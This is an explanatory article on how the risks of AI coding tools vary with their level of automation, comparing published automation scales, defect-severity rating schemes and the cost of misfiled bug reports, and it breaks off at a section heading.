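# AI tools in software development: how risk changes with the level of automation, and how people keep control of decisions

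## What AI tools do in software development, and how to place one on a scale of automation

Software development is the work of writing, testing, releasing and running computer programs. Most of this work changes existing programs, for example by adding a feature, fixing a fault or updating an outside library. A busy team makes many such changes a day. For decades, autocomplete tools completed one word or symbol at a time. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), TabNine began around 2018 to suggest whole functions learned from public code, and GitHub Copilot later did the same. From late 2022, ChatGPT let people ask for code in plain language. Later tools can edit many files, run commands and put a finished program into service.

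An AI component is any AI tool or model used to build, test, release or run software. It can only suggest an action, act once a person agrees, or act alone. Its level of automation is how much of a decision it makes and carries out before a person can intervene. Someone sets that level, often by leaving a default in place. Judging whether the level is appropriate requires knowing where in the work the AI acts and which decision it makes there.

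### One change, from request to operation

Customers of an online shop might want to correct a delivery address after ordering. Somebody at the shop records the request as an issue, an entry in the team's list of work. The same list holds reports of defects, which are flaws in code, design or data that can make software behave wrongly, such as an address form that accepts an empty postcode. An AI component may already read reports as they arrive, predict which part of the program each one concerns and propose who should deal with it.

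The next step is writing the code, which a developer with a completion tool does by typing as usual while the tool suggests the next few lines. A developer can also describe the feature in plain language to a coding agent and wait for the agent to write it. A coding agent is an AI component that plans and carries out several steps itself, such as editing files and running commands.

Jha and colleagues describe the agent's work as a loop. The software around the model first gathers the request, the relevant source files, configuration and often a standing file of project instructions. It has to select this material because a large project does not fit into the text the model can read at one time. The model then draws up a plan and issues tool calls, for example to run a command, install a package or query a database, and the surrounding software carries them out. Next the system builds the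 program and runs the tests. It adds any error messages and failed tests to the material, and the model tries again. The agent might repeat this loop a dozen times on the address feature before a person sees any of the work.

A check is any step that can stop an error before it does harm. One kind is a test, a short program that runs a piece of the product and compares the result with the right answer. Reviews and approvals are also checks, as is a staged release, in which a new version goes to a small share of users first.

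When the code seems ready, the developer or the agent opens a pull request (some companies say "merge request"), a proposed set of code changes that others can examine before somebody merges it into the shared code. Each new set of changes also triggers automatic checks. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) lists the usual ones: searching for leftover to-do notes, checking for consistent formatting, and testing whether the new code breaks existing functions or fails to work with connected programs. A person then reads the changed code, which engineers call code review. AI components also comment at this stage, and some review code that other AI components wrote.

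After the merge, an automated pipeline builds the new version and puts it on the servers. Agents with wide permissions can edit that pipeline, rewrite the templates that describe the servers, obtain cloud resources and deploy the program. Once the address page is live, another AI component may monitor error rates, detect that the page slows down payments, and either recommend restoring the previous version or restore it automatically.

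The same mistake does more harm the further along this path it happens, partly because it can affect more systems, users or records. Engineers often call this reach the "blast radius". A bad suggestion in an open file affects the line under the cursor, while a bad command on the live database can affect every customer's address.

How much of this work AI does in 2026 depends on what one counts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai put the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell such tools. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured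 the share industry-wide; in a survey by the company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

Counts of pull requests give lower figures. Tom's Hardware reported that GitHub, the largest host of shared code, says agents started over 40% of the pull requests on its platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied more than 700 software companies up to March 2026 and found that agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests and 23.3% of review comments, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The two sets of figures can be expected to differ because GitHub's covers everything on its platform, while the researchers' covers companies that use one analytics product.

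These numbers measure how much of the code AI writes. The level of automation also depends on how much control people keep, which needs a separate measurement. Engineers approve the code behind Google's 75%, but a company could reach the same share with a person pressing a key to accept each line or with nobody looking at the code.

### Where the AI acts, and what kind of AI it is

In *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering*, Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar (2018) proposed a still useful way to classify uses of AI in software engineering. They designed AI-SEAL (AI in Software Engineering Application Levels) to help companies weigh the risks and costs of an AI component before adopting it. It has three facets: the point of application, the type of AI, and the level of automation.

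The point of application is when the AI acts and what it acts on. At the *process* point, it supports development without directly altering the code that will ship, for example by ranking tests so that testers know which to run first. At the *product* point, it directly affects the source code, as when it repairs defects automatically. At the *runtime* point, it affects the deployed system while people are using it.

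Some tools span two points, and Feldt and colleagues classify these by the later one, so runtime overrides product and product overrides process. In their example, if developers train a neural network for a self-driving car, compile it into the software and ship it, the AI acts on the product. If the network keeps updating itself from what the car encounters, it acts at runtime. They choose the later point because people generally have less opportunity there to examine what the AI has done or to step in.

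That reasoning helps with a case common in 2026, where an agent is allowed to merge code into a project whose pipeline releases every merge to customers within minutes. Although the agent itself changes only source code, people have as little time to intervene as they would with a runtime tool, so it seems safer to class it as one.

For the type of AI, Feldt and colleagues borrowed the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's division into five "tribes": symbolic reasoning, neural networks, evolutionary search, Bayesian statistics, and learning by analogy. They included this facet because people can inspect the results of some techniques but not others. A short decision rule found by evolutionary search, for example, is easier to check before release than an opaque neural network. They expected this facet to become outdated fastest, and it has, because nearly every coding tool now in the news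 runs on a large language model, which is a neural network. The facet therefore hardly separates one tool from another. Gren and Feldt (2025), in *Cross-Functional AI Task Forces (X-FAITs) for AI Transformation of Software Organizations*, kept the facet in their work at a large Swedish manufacturer but used it to ask more practical questions, such as how much experience the organisation has with the technology and whether it has the data for the task.

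### The ten levels

Feldt and colleagues took their scale for the level of automation from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised it for people who share control with machines. The table paraphrases the scale and applies each level to one decision at the online shop, where the new address page has started to fail and something has to be done.

| Level | Who does what | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
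| 1 | The person finds the options, chooses and acts | An engineer works out the cause and a remedy alone |
| 2 | The computer offers options, which the person may ignore | A tool lists everything that might help |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options; the person chooses | The tool leaves two: restore the old version or switch the page off |
| 4 | The computer narrows the options and recommends one; the person still decides and acts | The tool recommends the old version; the engineer restores it |
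| 5 | The computer recommends one option and carries it out if the person approves | The engineer presses "approve" and the tool restores it |
| 6 | The computer decides, but the person can veto before it acts | The tool will restore it in ten minutes unless somebody objects |
| 7 | The computer decides and acts, and must report afterwards | The tool restores it and sends a message |
| 8 | The computer decides and acts, and reports only if asked | The engineer finds out on looking into the matter |
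| 9 | The computer decides and acts, and reports only if it judges a report worthwhile | The tool may stay silent about a brief failure |
| 10 | The computer judges whether to act at all, and whether to report | Nobody at the shop need know there was a decision |

Some steps on the scale change a person's control more than others. Up to level 4, the person has to carry out the action, so nothing happens if they are inattentive. At level 5, the tool acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless a person objects, so an action can go ahead while the engineer responsible is asleep. From level 7 on, people can reverse an action but cannot prevent it. Levels 8 to 10 mostly concern what people find out about the tool's actions. The move from level 5 to 6 therefore deserves more thought than the move from 2 to 3. Because the steps are unequal, averaging levels across a set of tools also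 makes little sense.

Feldt and colleagues used AI-SEAL to classify 15 papers from RAISE, a workshop on combining AI with software engineering. They took ten papers from 2015 and 2016 and drew five more at random. They classified twelve at the process point and three at the product point. Two papers discussed runtime use, but as future work. Eleven were at automation level 4 or below, including one at level 2 about a tool that suggests how severe a defect is. The other four were at level 7 or 9.

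The exercise shows little more than that the categories can be applied. Feldt and colleagues sorted the papers themselves, and at least one placement is open to argument. They placed a testing tool at level 7 that learns the normal communication between parts of an embedded system and alerts engineers only when it detects something invalid. Level 7 requires a report every time, so a tool that reports only suspicious cases fits the wording of level 9 at least as well. The counts also do not describe the field as a whole. Feldt and colleagues suspected that the lack of runtime cases reflected a bias of the workshop, and all 15 papers predate today's coding agents. In 2025, Gren and Feldt judged that systems built on large language models usually operate between levels 3 and 7.

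### Four present-day tools on the two axes

A tool usually makes several decisions, so placing it on the scale starts with choosing one of them. In most cases, where that decision takes effect and what happens if nobody responds then determine the level. The placements below apply the wording of AI-SEAL to four kinds of tool.

| Tool | Decision | Point of application | Level if a person decides | Level if the tool acts first |
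|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Which lines go into the open file | Product | 2 to 4 | Rarely an option |
| Defect sorter | Which label and which team a report gets | Process | 2 to 5 | 7, or 8 if it sends no notice |
| Agent that opens pull requests | Whether its change enters the shared code | Product | 5 | 6 or 7, with automatic merging |
| Agent that changes live infrastructure | Whether to alter the running system | Runtime | 4 or 5 | 6 or 7 |

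The automation level of code completion depends on which decision is being rated. If the decision is what enters the product, a menu of possible endings is level 2 or 3 and a single grey suggestion is level 4, because the developer still has to keep the line, save it and submit it. If the decision is what text goes into the open file, code completion could be rated level 5, because the tool inserts the text when the developer presses a key.

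The defect sorter never touches the product, so its place on the first axis stays the same even though its level can vary widely. Many teams would begin with suggested labels. Once people accept nearly all of them, it is tempting to let the tool apply the labels directly, and ticking a single checkbox raises the level from 2 to 7.

The agent that opens pull requests is at different levels of automation for different decisions. A reviewer decides whether its work enters the shared code, so the merge is at level 5. But while working, the agent makes hundreds of choices about files, commands and packages, and in many set-ups nobody approves them. These choices are at level 7 if the agent reports them and level 8 if it only records them in a log. A team that says "a person approves everything the agent does" may be thinking only of the merge.

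An agent that changes live infrastructure may add servers, restart a service or alter a network rule. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) contains a scale for such systems that ties the level to how critical the action is. A "supervised" system recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and a person decides. A "conditional" system carries out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision and passes anything outside its domain to people. A "governed autonomous" system also carries out highly critical actions, within a bounded domain and under a rule that protects reversibility. The same "conditional" agent could thus be at level 7 when it restarts a service and at level 5 when it changes a database.

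### One product, several levels

A tool's level of automation can depend more on its settings than on which product it is. Jha and colleagues define six levels for coding tools by what the agent may do without permission and what a person must still approve. L0 is autocomplete, and at L1 the tool produces fragments of code in response to a prompt. At L2 it proposes edits across several files, and the developer accepts or rejects each set. At L3 it runs commands and tests and installs packages while the developer supervises and approves the risky steps. At L4 it works without step-by-step approval, and a person sees only the finished outcome. At L5 it starts maintenance tasks on its own, while people write the policy that governs it and handle exceptions.

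Two of these steps change what an error can affect. From L3, a mistake can affect the developer's own machine or a build server, because the agent acts instead of proposing. From L4, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it. Jha and colleagues note that the same coding agent may operate at L2 when each change needs approval and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud. On the ten-level scale, its edits move from level 5 to level 7 or 8 with no change to the model.

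Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, write the same idea as a formula:

AutonomyLevel = *f*(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

The task is the piece of work, and the context is its setting, such as a regulated industry or a prototype. The collaboration pattern is who works with whom and how they reach decisions. If any of these changes, the same actor may be at a different level. In the formula, *f* stands for a judgement that somebody has to make, not a numerical calculation.

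Hasan and colleagues then separate four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it into parts, to start new tasks, and to rearrange the collaboration. From these they build five levels, which they roughly match to the ten-level scale. A passive tool corresponds to level 1, and an assistant that makes suggestions corresponds to levels 2 to 4. An executor that carries out assigned tasks corresponds to levels 5 and 6, an actor that splits and starts tasks within its assignment to levels 6 and 7, and an orchestrator that may also reorganise the work to levels 8 to 10.

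The match is useful but loose, because Hasan and colleagues rate all the authority an actor holds, while the Sheridan-Verplank scale rates one decision at a time. A coding agent that divides its assignment into sub-tasks and starts them by itself is rated 6 or 7, even where a reviewer approves every merge at level 5, and both ratings are defensible.

### What later scales add, and where they disagree

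Several researchers have found that a ten-level scale taken from machine control fits programming poorly. Melegati and Guerra (2023), in *DAnTE*, criticize AI-SEAL for importing its scale without considering how software work differs, and for focusing on AI, which leaves out a long history of other tools. Their own taxonomy runs from 0 to 5: no automation, informer, suggester, local generator, global generator, and full generator. A checker that flags a syntax error is an informer (level 1), auto-completion is a suggester (level 2), and GitHub Copilot, which in 2023 could write a function or a class from a comment, is a local generator (level 3). A global generator (level 4) would design and write a complete solution for a developer to verify, but at the time they saw no tool that did so reliably.

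This scale mainly tracks the size of what a tool produces, which AI-SEAL misses. Melegati and Guerra class Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes newer versions of a project's outside libraries, as a suggester, while an agent that designs and writes a whole application would be a global generator. If a person approves each merge, AI-SEAL puts both at level 5, although the agent's work gives a reviewer far more to examine. Melegati and Guerra's scale captures control less well. The developer always verifies the result below its level 5, so it has no place for a small change that a tool merges by itself.

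Schieferdecker's taxonomy in *Augmenting software engineering with AI*, called ai4se, records whether the AI is used to understand, generate or improve something, and which activity it supports, from requirements to monitoring. It also updates the types of AI with categories for generative and agentic systems. Its levels of automation are coarse. L0 is no AI; at L1 the developer receives options, at L2 the AI selects among predefined options, at L3 it does so by itself in simple standard cases, and at L4 it works without the developer. Schieferdecker classified a code-completion tool, GitHub Copilot and RepairAgent all at L3, although RepairAgent plans and carries out repairs on its own. Code completion seems to fit her description of L1 better, since the developer chooses and adapts the suggestions. With all three at the same level, a manager cannot use the scale to judge which of them needs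 closer watching.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of Automated Code Generation (LACG)*, assign a level to a tool's declared configuration, together with a task and the conditions the tool is meant to work in, rather than to a brand. They also add fallback responsibility, which specifies who has to take over when the tool fails. Staron summarises the levels in *Levels of automated code development…*. Inline completion is L1, writing whole functions from a prompt is L2, and multi-step jobs such as fixing a bug are L3, with a person as the final fallback. At L4 the system itself is responsible for the operational fallback for whole subsystems, and at L5 it has that responsibility in any domain.

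Chen and colleagues applied this scale to 30 current configurations and found six at L1, nine at L2, fifteen at L3 and none higher. Three independent raters, working from the same prepared records, agreed exactly on 28 of the 30. That is better evidence of a usable scale than AI-SEAL's 15 papers provide, but the raters read public documentation and did not run the tools, so the result reflects what vendors say their tools do. The absence of tools above L3 also does not show that people supervise these tools as they work. An agent that works unattended and merges its own code would be L4 for Jha and colleagues, because nobody approves its steps, but L3 for Chen and colleagues as long as a person has to fix what it gets wrong.

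*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the role left to the user. An operator (L1) directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (L2) shares planning and tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant (L3) gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does most of the work. An approver (L4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer (L5) can read the logs and press an emergency stop. The paper's table, which reflects public releases in June 2025, places Microsoft Copilot at L1, GitHub's Copilot agent at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4.

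They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the range of things an agent can do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy but low agency. This distinction helps people choosing settings, because they can restrict an agent's tools separately from its freedom to use them.

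Feng and colleagues are less convincing on measurement. They propose running an agent on test tasks, first with no help and then with increasing user involvement until it passes a chosen threshold. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. A team may have set the same agent to ask more or less often than it needs to.

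| Scale | What rises with the level | Code completion | Agent that opens pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-SEAL, levels 1 to 10 | The computer's part in one decision | 2 to 4 | 5 for the merge |
| DAnTE, 0 to 5 | The size of what the tool produces | 2 | 3 or 4, by the size of the task |
| ai4se, L0 to L4 | How far the AI selects and acts by itself | L3 | L3, going by the repair agent |
| LACG, L0 to L5 | The size of the task, then who handles failure | L1 | L3 |
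| Feng and colleagues, L1 to L5 | The user's distance from the work | L1 | L3 or L4 |

Level numbers are not interchangeable between scales, so the effect of a rule that cites a level depends on the scale. Suppose a company forbids every AI component "above level 3". On the scale of Chen and colleagues, the rule permits all 30 configurations they examined. On Schieferdecker's scale, it permits an agent that repairs code on its own. On the Sheridan-Verplank scale, it forbids a completion tool from recommending a single line.

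## Rating how serious an error would be

Two tools at the same level of automation can carry very different risks. Both may act without asking, but one may restart a web page while the other may delete customer records. To choose a level sensibly, a team also has to rate how much harm the AI's mistakes could do.

Software teams rate both severity and priority, which people often confuse. Severity is how much harm a defect or an action does if it takes effect, while priority is how urgently the team should fix a defect. At the online shop, a misspelled company name on the front page has low severity, but the shop will want it fixed within the hour. A fault that destroys order records during a yearly export is severe, but if the next export is eleven months away, other work can come first. Priority also depends on deadlines, how much work the fix takes and who is complaining.

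Tools can merge severity and priority. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) describe CyberTriage, a program they built to predict the severity of defect reports. When it exports reports to the issue tracker Jira, it turns "Critical" into the priority "Highest" and "Trivial" into "Lowest". A wrong severity prediction therefore also affects how soon someone looks at the report.

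### Classes, types and scores

The simplest scheme is an ordered list of severity classes. The Eclipse project, which makes programming tools, has used the Bugzilla tracker, where a reporter picks from blocker, critical, major, normal, minor and trivial. Kanatov and colleagues use four classes: critical for crashes, data loss and security holes; major for significant functions that no longer work; minor for small inconveniences; and trivial for cosmetic faults.

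Such a list is easy to use, but many people never choose from it. Of 361,006 Eclipse reports, 67% have the default value, "normal". Kanatov and colleagues also cite Tian and colleagues, who found that about half of the duplicate reports in three projects had different severities, although they described the same problem.

IEEE 1044, a standard for classifying software anomalies, defines a more detailed record. It distinguishes a defect from a failure, an event in which the software does not do what it should. One defect can cause thousands of failures or none. For example, an address form that mishandles one country causes no failures if the shop never delivers there. The standard has separate fields for severity and priority, as well as fields for the kind of defect, its effect, and the activities in which people introduced and found it.

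Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) is mainly for learning what kinds of mistake a team makes. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) describes its attributes, which include a defect's type, impact, source and trigger (how somebody found it). The types include assignment (a wrong or missing value), checking (poor validation or error handling), interface (a mismatch between parts of the program), algorithm and timing. The type alone does not show how severe a defect is, since an address form that accepts an empty postcode and a payment page that accepts a forged confirmation both have checking defects. The types are more useful for improving the process, because a team with many checking defects knows to work on validation. However, classifying existing reports takes a lot of work by people who know both the scheme and the system, according to *AutoODC*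 (Huang, Ng and colleagues).

The usual scheme for rating security flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3, which Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) explain in *Narratives Mislead*, an assessor rates eight metrics. Four concern how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. Three rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, scope, records whether the damage crosses into a part of the system under a different security authority. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10, where 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or above critical.

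Suppose any logged-in customer of the shop can see and alter some details of other customers' orders. If the attack is easy to carry out over the network and the damage to both confidentiality and integrity is low, the formula gives 5.4 (medium). If the assessor instead judges the loss of confidentiality to be high because of the details exposed, the score becomes 7.1 (high), so one judgement changes the flaw's class even though the formula is exact. Version 4, published in 2023, drops the scope metric and rates damage to other systems separately.

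### Multiplying ranks in failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers can also rate errors before any have happened. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a system could fail, describe the effects, and give each failure three ranks, usually from 1 to 10. They then multiply the ranks to get a risk priority number:

RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*

*S* is the severity of the effect, and *O* is occurrence, or how often the failure is likely to happen. *D* is detection, which is rated higher when the failure is harder to detect, so a 10 means that the existing checks will almost certainly miss it. The team deals first with the failures that have the highest product of the three ratings.

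The three ranks suit decisions about automation because they separate how severe a harm would be from how likely the team is to stop it. If a team lets an agent merge its own changes without approval, a bad change to the address page is as severe as before, but *D* rises because the team has removed a check that might have caught it.

Multiplying the ranks is less sound, because they are ordinal and give an order but not the distances between steps. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. In an invented example from the shop, a faulty script that overwrites every customer's address (*S* = 9, *O* = 2, *D* = 3) has an RPN of 54, the same as a confirmation message that appears in the wrong language (*S* = 3, *O* = 6, *D* = 3).

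Suppose that severity 9 stands for a loss of $300,000 and severity 3 for $100, while occurrence 2 means one change in 10,000 and occurrence 6 means one in 100. Before any checks, the overwritten addresses cost an average of $30 per change and the wrong language costs $1. Multiplying the ratings hid this difference because it treated a 9 as three times as bad as a 3. The RPN also depends on arbitrary labels. If the team had rated the first failure's severity as 10, its RPN would be 60, even though nobody had learned anything new about the failure.

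A team can avoid the worst of this problem by considering severity before the RPN, so that a frequent nuisance never outranks a rare disaster. The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook, published by AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN with a table of action priorities that gives severity the most weight. A team with usable figures for an error's financial cost and probability can multiply those instead.

### How serious the defects in AI-written code are

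The largest recent comparison of human and AI code, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), covers 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C. The researchers took human-written functions from about 34,000 public repositories and had three AI models write their own versions from each function's description and first line. DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) wrote code in all three languages. The third model was GPT-3.5-turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C, both from OpenAI. The researchers then checked every version with programs that search code for known bad patterns, and sorted the ordinary defects by ODC type.

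The table gives the share of functions with at least one finding. The percentages for C defects in the first and last columns come from dividing the published counts.

| Language and finding | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defect | 55.5% | 38.8% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, defect | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
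| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, defect | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| C, security | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

For ordinary defects, the choice of model matters more than whether a person or an AI wrote the code. People and AI also produce different kinds of defect. AI-written functions very often declare an input and never use it, which is usually harmless. Nearly half of the defects flagged in people's Python code came from a single rule against using another component's internal parts, which experienced developers often break on purpose. It is therefore hard to judge harm from counts like these.

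Semgrep, a program that checks code for security problems, found 2,243 cases in people's Python code where an attacker might run commands on the server, against 13,419 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 10,908 for DeepSeek-Coder and 7,318 for Qwen2.5-Coder. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's code wrote sensitive information into log files about eight times as often as people's code did. Semgrep also assigns a severity to each finding. In Java, people's code had 889 findings in the two highest severity classes, and the AI models' code had between 1.6 and 10.9 times as many.

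In C the order reverses, with 13,565 such findings for people, 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder, 6,580 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 5,941 for gpt-oss-20B. Most of the difference comes from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. But people's C functions were about twice as long as the AI versions, or more. Dividing the published counts by average function length gives rough rates of 1.8 findings per thousand lines for people, 1.5 for gpt-oss-20B, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder, so AI's advantage in C mostly disappears. This correction is imperfect because some of the shorter functions leave out error handling that the originals had, and 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C outputs were empty or invalid.

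These generators are old by 2026 standards, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks where the earlier models had done badly. Its functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java, and its code had about as many ordinary defects (933 against 947). It had security findings on 30.2% of tasks, against 22.7% for people. High-severity findings were clearly more common only in Python, at 7.5% against 1.5% (15 tasks against 3). In Java and C the rates were about equal. Newer models may have closed much of the gap in everyday quality while still making some dangerous errors, but the evidence is limited to 200 tasks per language, all chosen for their difficulty.

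The evidence has other limits. Nobody ran the code, so a finding is a suspicious pattern, not a proven fault. Semgrep's severity ratings also don't reflect where a function will run, though the same flaw matters more on a payment server than in a private script. The models wrote each function in one attempt, whereas a coding agent would run tests and revise. The 2025 study by Cotroneo and colleagues reached similar conclusions for Python and Java, but it came from the same team and used the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

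Research on code already in public projects avoids the artificial setting of an experiment but lacks a comparison with human-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Schreiber and Tippe, who examined 7,703 files on GitHub that developers had credited to AI tools. They found a detectable security weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python. Without similar files written by people, that figure cannot show whether AI made the code less secure.

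### When AI does the rating

A busy project may receive more reports than people can rate carefully, so predicting severity is an obvious task for AI. Iliev, Karasneh and colleagues (2012) observed that developers routinely leave the severity field at its default. Their paper, *Automated prediction of defect severity based on codifying design knowledge using ontologies*, proposes predicting severity with an ontology, a formal description of concepts and their relations that a program can reason with. The people responsible for the system supply information about its design and set the classification rules in advance. The program then links a defect to the system qualities it threatens, such as security or performance, and derives a severity.

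*An online corpus of UML design models*, a Leiden thesis that calls the approach MAPDESO, reports that the predictions did well when compared with a company's own severity ratings. That is a weak test if the company's developers also left the default ratings in place. An advantage of the method is that a person can read the rules to find out why a defect got its rating.

Feldt and colleagues placed this severity tool at the process point and at automation level 2. They considered the risk low because people still make the decisions and a team can recover from a poor suggestion. They argued that at level 6 or above, the same tool could disrupt development or lead to decisions that lower the product's quality.

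Recent tools read the text of the bug report instead. Kanatov and colleagues tested several, including CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and two general models that can run on a laptop. They tested each on the same 2,000 Eclipse reports, with roughly 500 in each of four classes, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Share of critical reports found |
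|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions only | 37% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions only | 37% | 13% |
| CodeBERT, trained on 16,000 reports | 52% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on 16,000 reports | 53% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on 16,000 reports | 52% | 69% |

The three trained models are almost equally accurate, but the trained Llama misses 64% of the critical reports, while the trained Qwen misses 31%. However, Qwen recognises only 21% of minor reports. A manager who compared only the models' accuracy would miss these differences. The researchers trained each model only once, so another run might distribute the errors differently. They conclude that no model they tested should route reports without a person checking the result.

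Accuracy is much higher when the task is easier. *Bug Severity Prediction in Software Projects Using Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares ten models that sort Eclipse bug reports into only two groups, high and low severity. DistilBERT, a small language model, had the best accuracy at 90.48%, but logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, was best at predicting high-severity bugs.

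Feng, Li and Zhang tested how well eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, could predict the severity of security flaws. They used 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that rewards outside researchers for reporting flaws, and compared each prediction with the CVSS rating that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on. The best accuracy from prompting was 49.58%, only about ten points higher than rating every report medium. Further training raised one small model's accuracy to 56.25%, but the team considers that figure optimistic because they chose the model's settings using the same 240 reports.

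Most of the wrong ratings were too high. Every prompted set-up overrated at least 45% of the reports, and when the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. The researchers attribute this partly to how people write such reports. Reporters who get larger rewards for more severe flaws describe what a flaw could lead to, and the models treat that possibility as fact. One report showed that a user could change an e-mail address without a password. A model inferred an account takeover, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the report 6.1. When the researchers restructured the report to separate claims from observed effects, the model scored it 4.2.

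Some mistakes were arithmetic errors. Two models output a score of 9.8 when the metrics they had selected should have given 10.0. A team can prevent this error by using ordinary code to calculate the score.

All the models in these two tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Feng and colleagues cite a study by Jafarikhah and colleagues in which GPT-5 was right on about 79% of individual CVSS metrics across more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities. If errors on the eight metrics were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only about 15% of vulnerabilities, although a wrong metric doesn't always change the severity class. Noisy labels also limit any model's measured accuracy, because a correct prediction counts as wrong when the original reporter chose the wrong value.

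### What a misfiled report costs

Rating a serious defect too low usually does more harm than rating a small one too high. If a tool marks a cosmetic fault as critical, somebody usually opens the report, corrects the rating and loses only a little time. If it marks a data leak as minor, the report goes to the bottom of the list, where the mistake is likely to go unnoticed while the leak continues.

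Overall accuracy hides this because it counts both mistakes equally. Serious reports are also rare, so a tool can score well overall while failing on them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (2026) identifies the scarcity of security reports as a limitation for tools that look for them.

In an invented example, a team receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 are critical. The tool files 40 of these correctly and misfiles 10 as something milder. It also marks 48 ordinary reports as critical. Each delayed critical report costs $20,000, and each false alarm costs $200 in staff time. At level 2, where the tool only suggests, a person catches 7 of the 10 misfiled reports. At level 7, where the tool files reports and notifies people afterwards, assume nobody catches any in time.

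| | Level 2 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical reports delayed | 3 | 10 |
| Cost of delays | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of 48 false alarms | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Total | $69,600 | $209,600 |

The tool correctly classifies 942 out of 1,000 reports as critical or not critical. A tool that never marked any report as critical would be right 950 times, but at level 7 it would cause delays costing $1,000,000.

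The table leaves out the cost of having a person review the reports. At level 2 somebody has to review all 1,000, and the saving of $140,000 covers this only if each review costs less than $140. That seems likely for a quick read by a developer, but not for a full investigation.

Many tools calculate a probability that a report is critical and mark it as such above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more critical reports and raises more false alarms. If *p* is the probability, *L* the cost of leaving a critical report unmarked and *F* the cost of a false alarm, marking the report is worthwhile when

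*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

At level 7, *L* is $20,000, so the threshold should be about 1%. At level 2, a person catches 7 in 10 of the reports that the tool misses, so the expected loss from each miss falls to $6,000 and the threshold rises to about 3%. Suppose lowering the threshold would find five more critical reports but raise 300 more false alarms, which cost $60,000. The change is worthwhile at level 7, where it avoids $100,000 in delays, but not at level 2, where it avoids only $30,000. A team that moves a tool from suggesting to deciding should therefore reconsider the threshold.

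The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that every false alarm does the same harm. The second assumption fails when the queue grows long, because real emergencies then wait behind false ones. In Kanatov and colleagues' balanced test, people who reviewed every report that the trained Llama rated major or critical would see 95% of the critical reports, but they would have to read 57% of all reports. The researchers estimate that the share to read would rise to about 74% in the mix of classes that Eclipse actually receives, leaving out "normal" reports and feature requests.

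The result at level 2 also depends heavily on the reviewers. If they are tired and catch 2 of the 10 misfiled reports instead of 7, the delays cost $160,000 and level 2 loses most of its advantage over level 7.

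## Tracing how an error spreads

Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to build the address-correction feature. The shop wants to allow corrections only until the parcel leaves the warehouse but doesn't say so in the request, and the agent writes code that lets customers change the address at any time. Tests, later features and other agents' plans may then build on this mistake.

### From a misread requirement to a passing test

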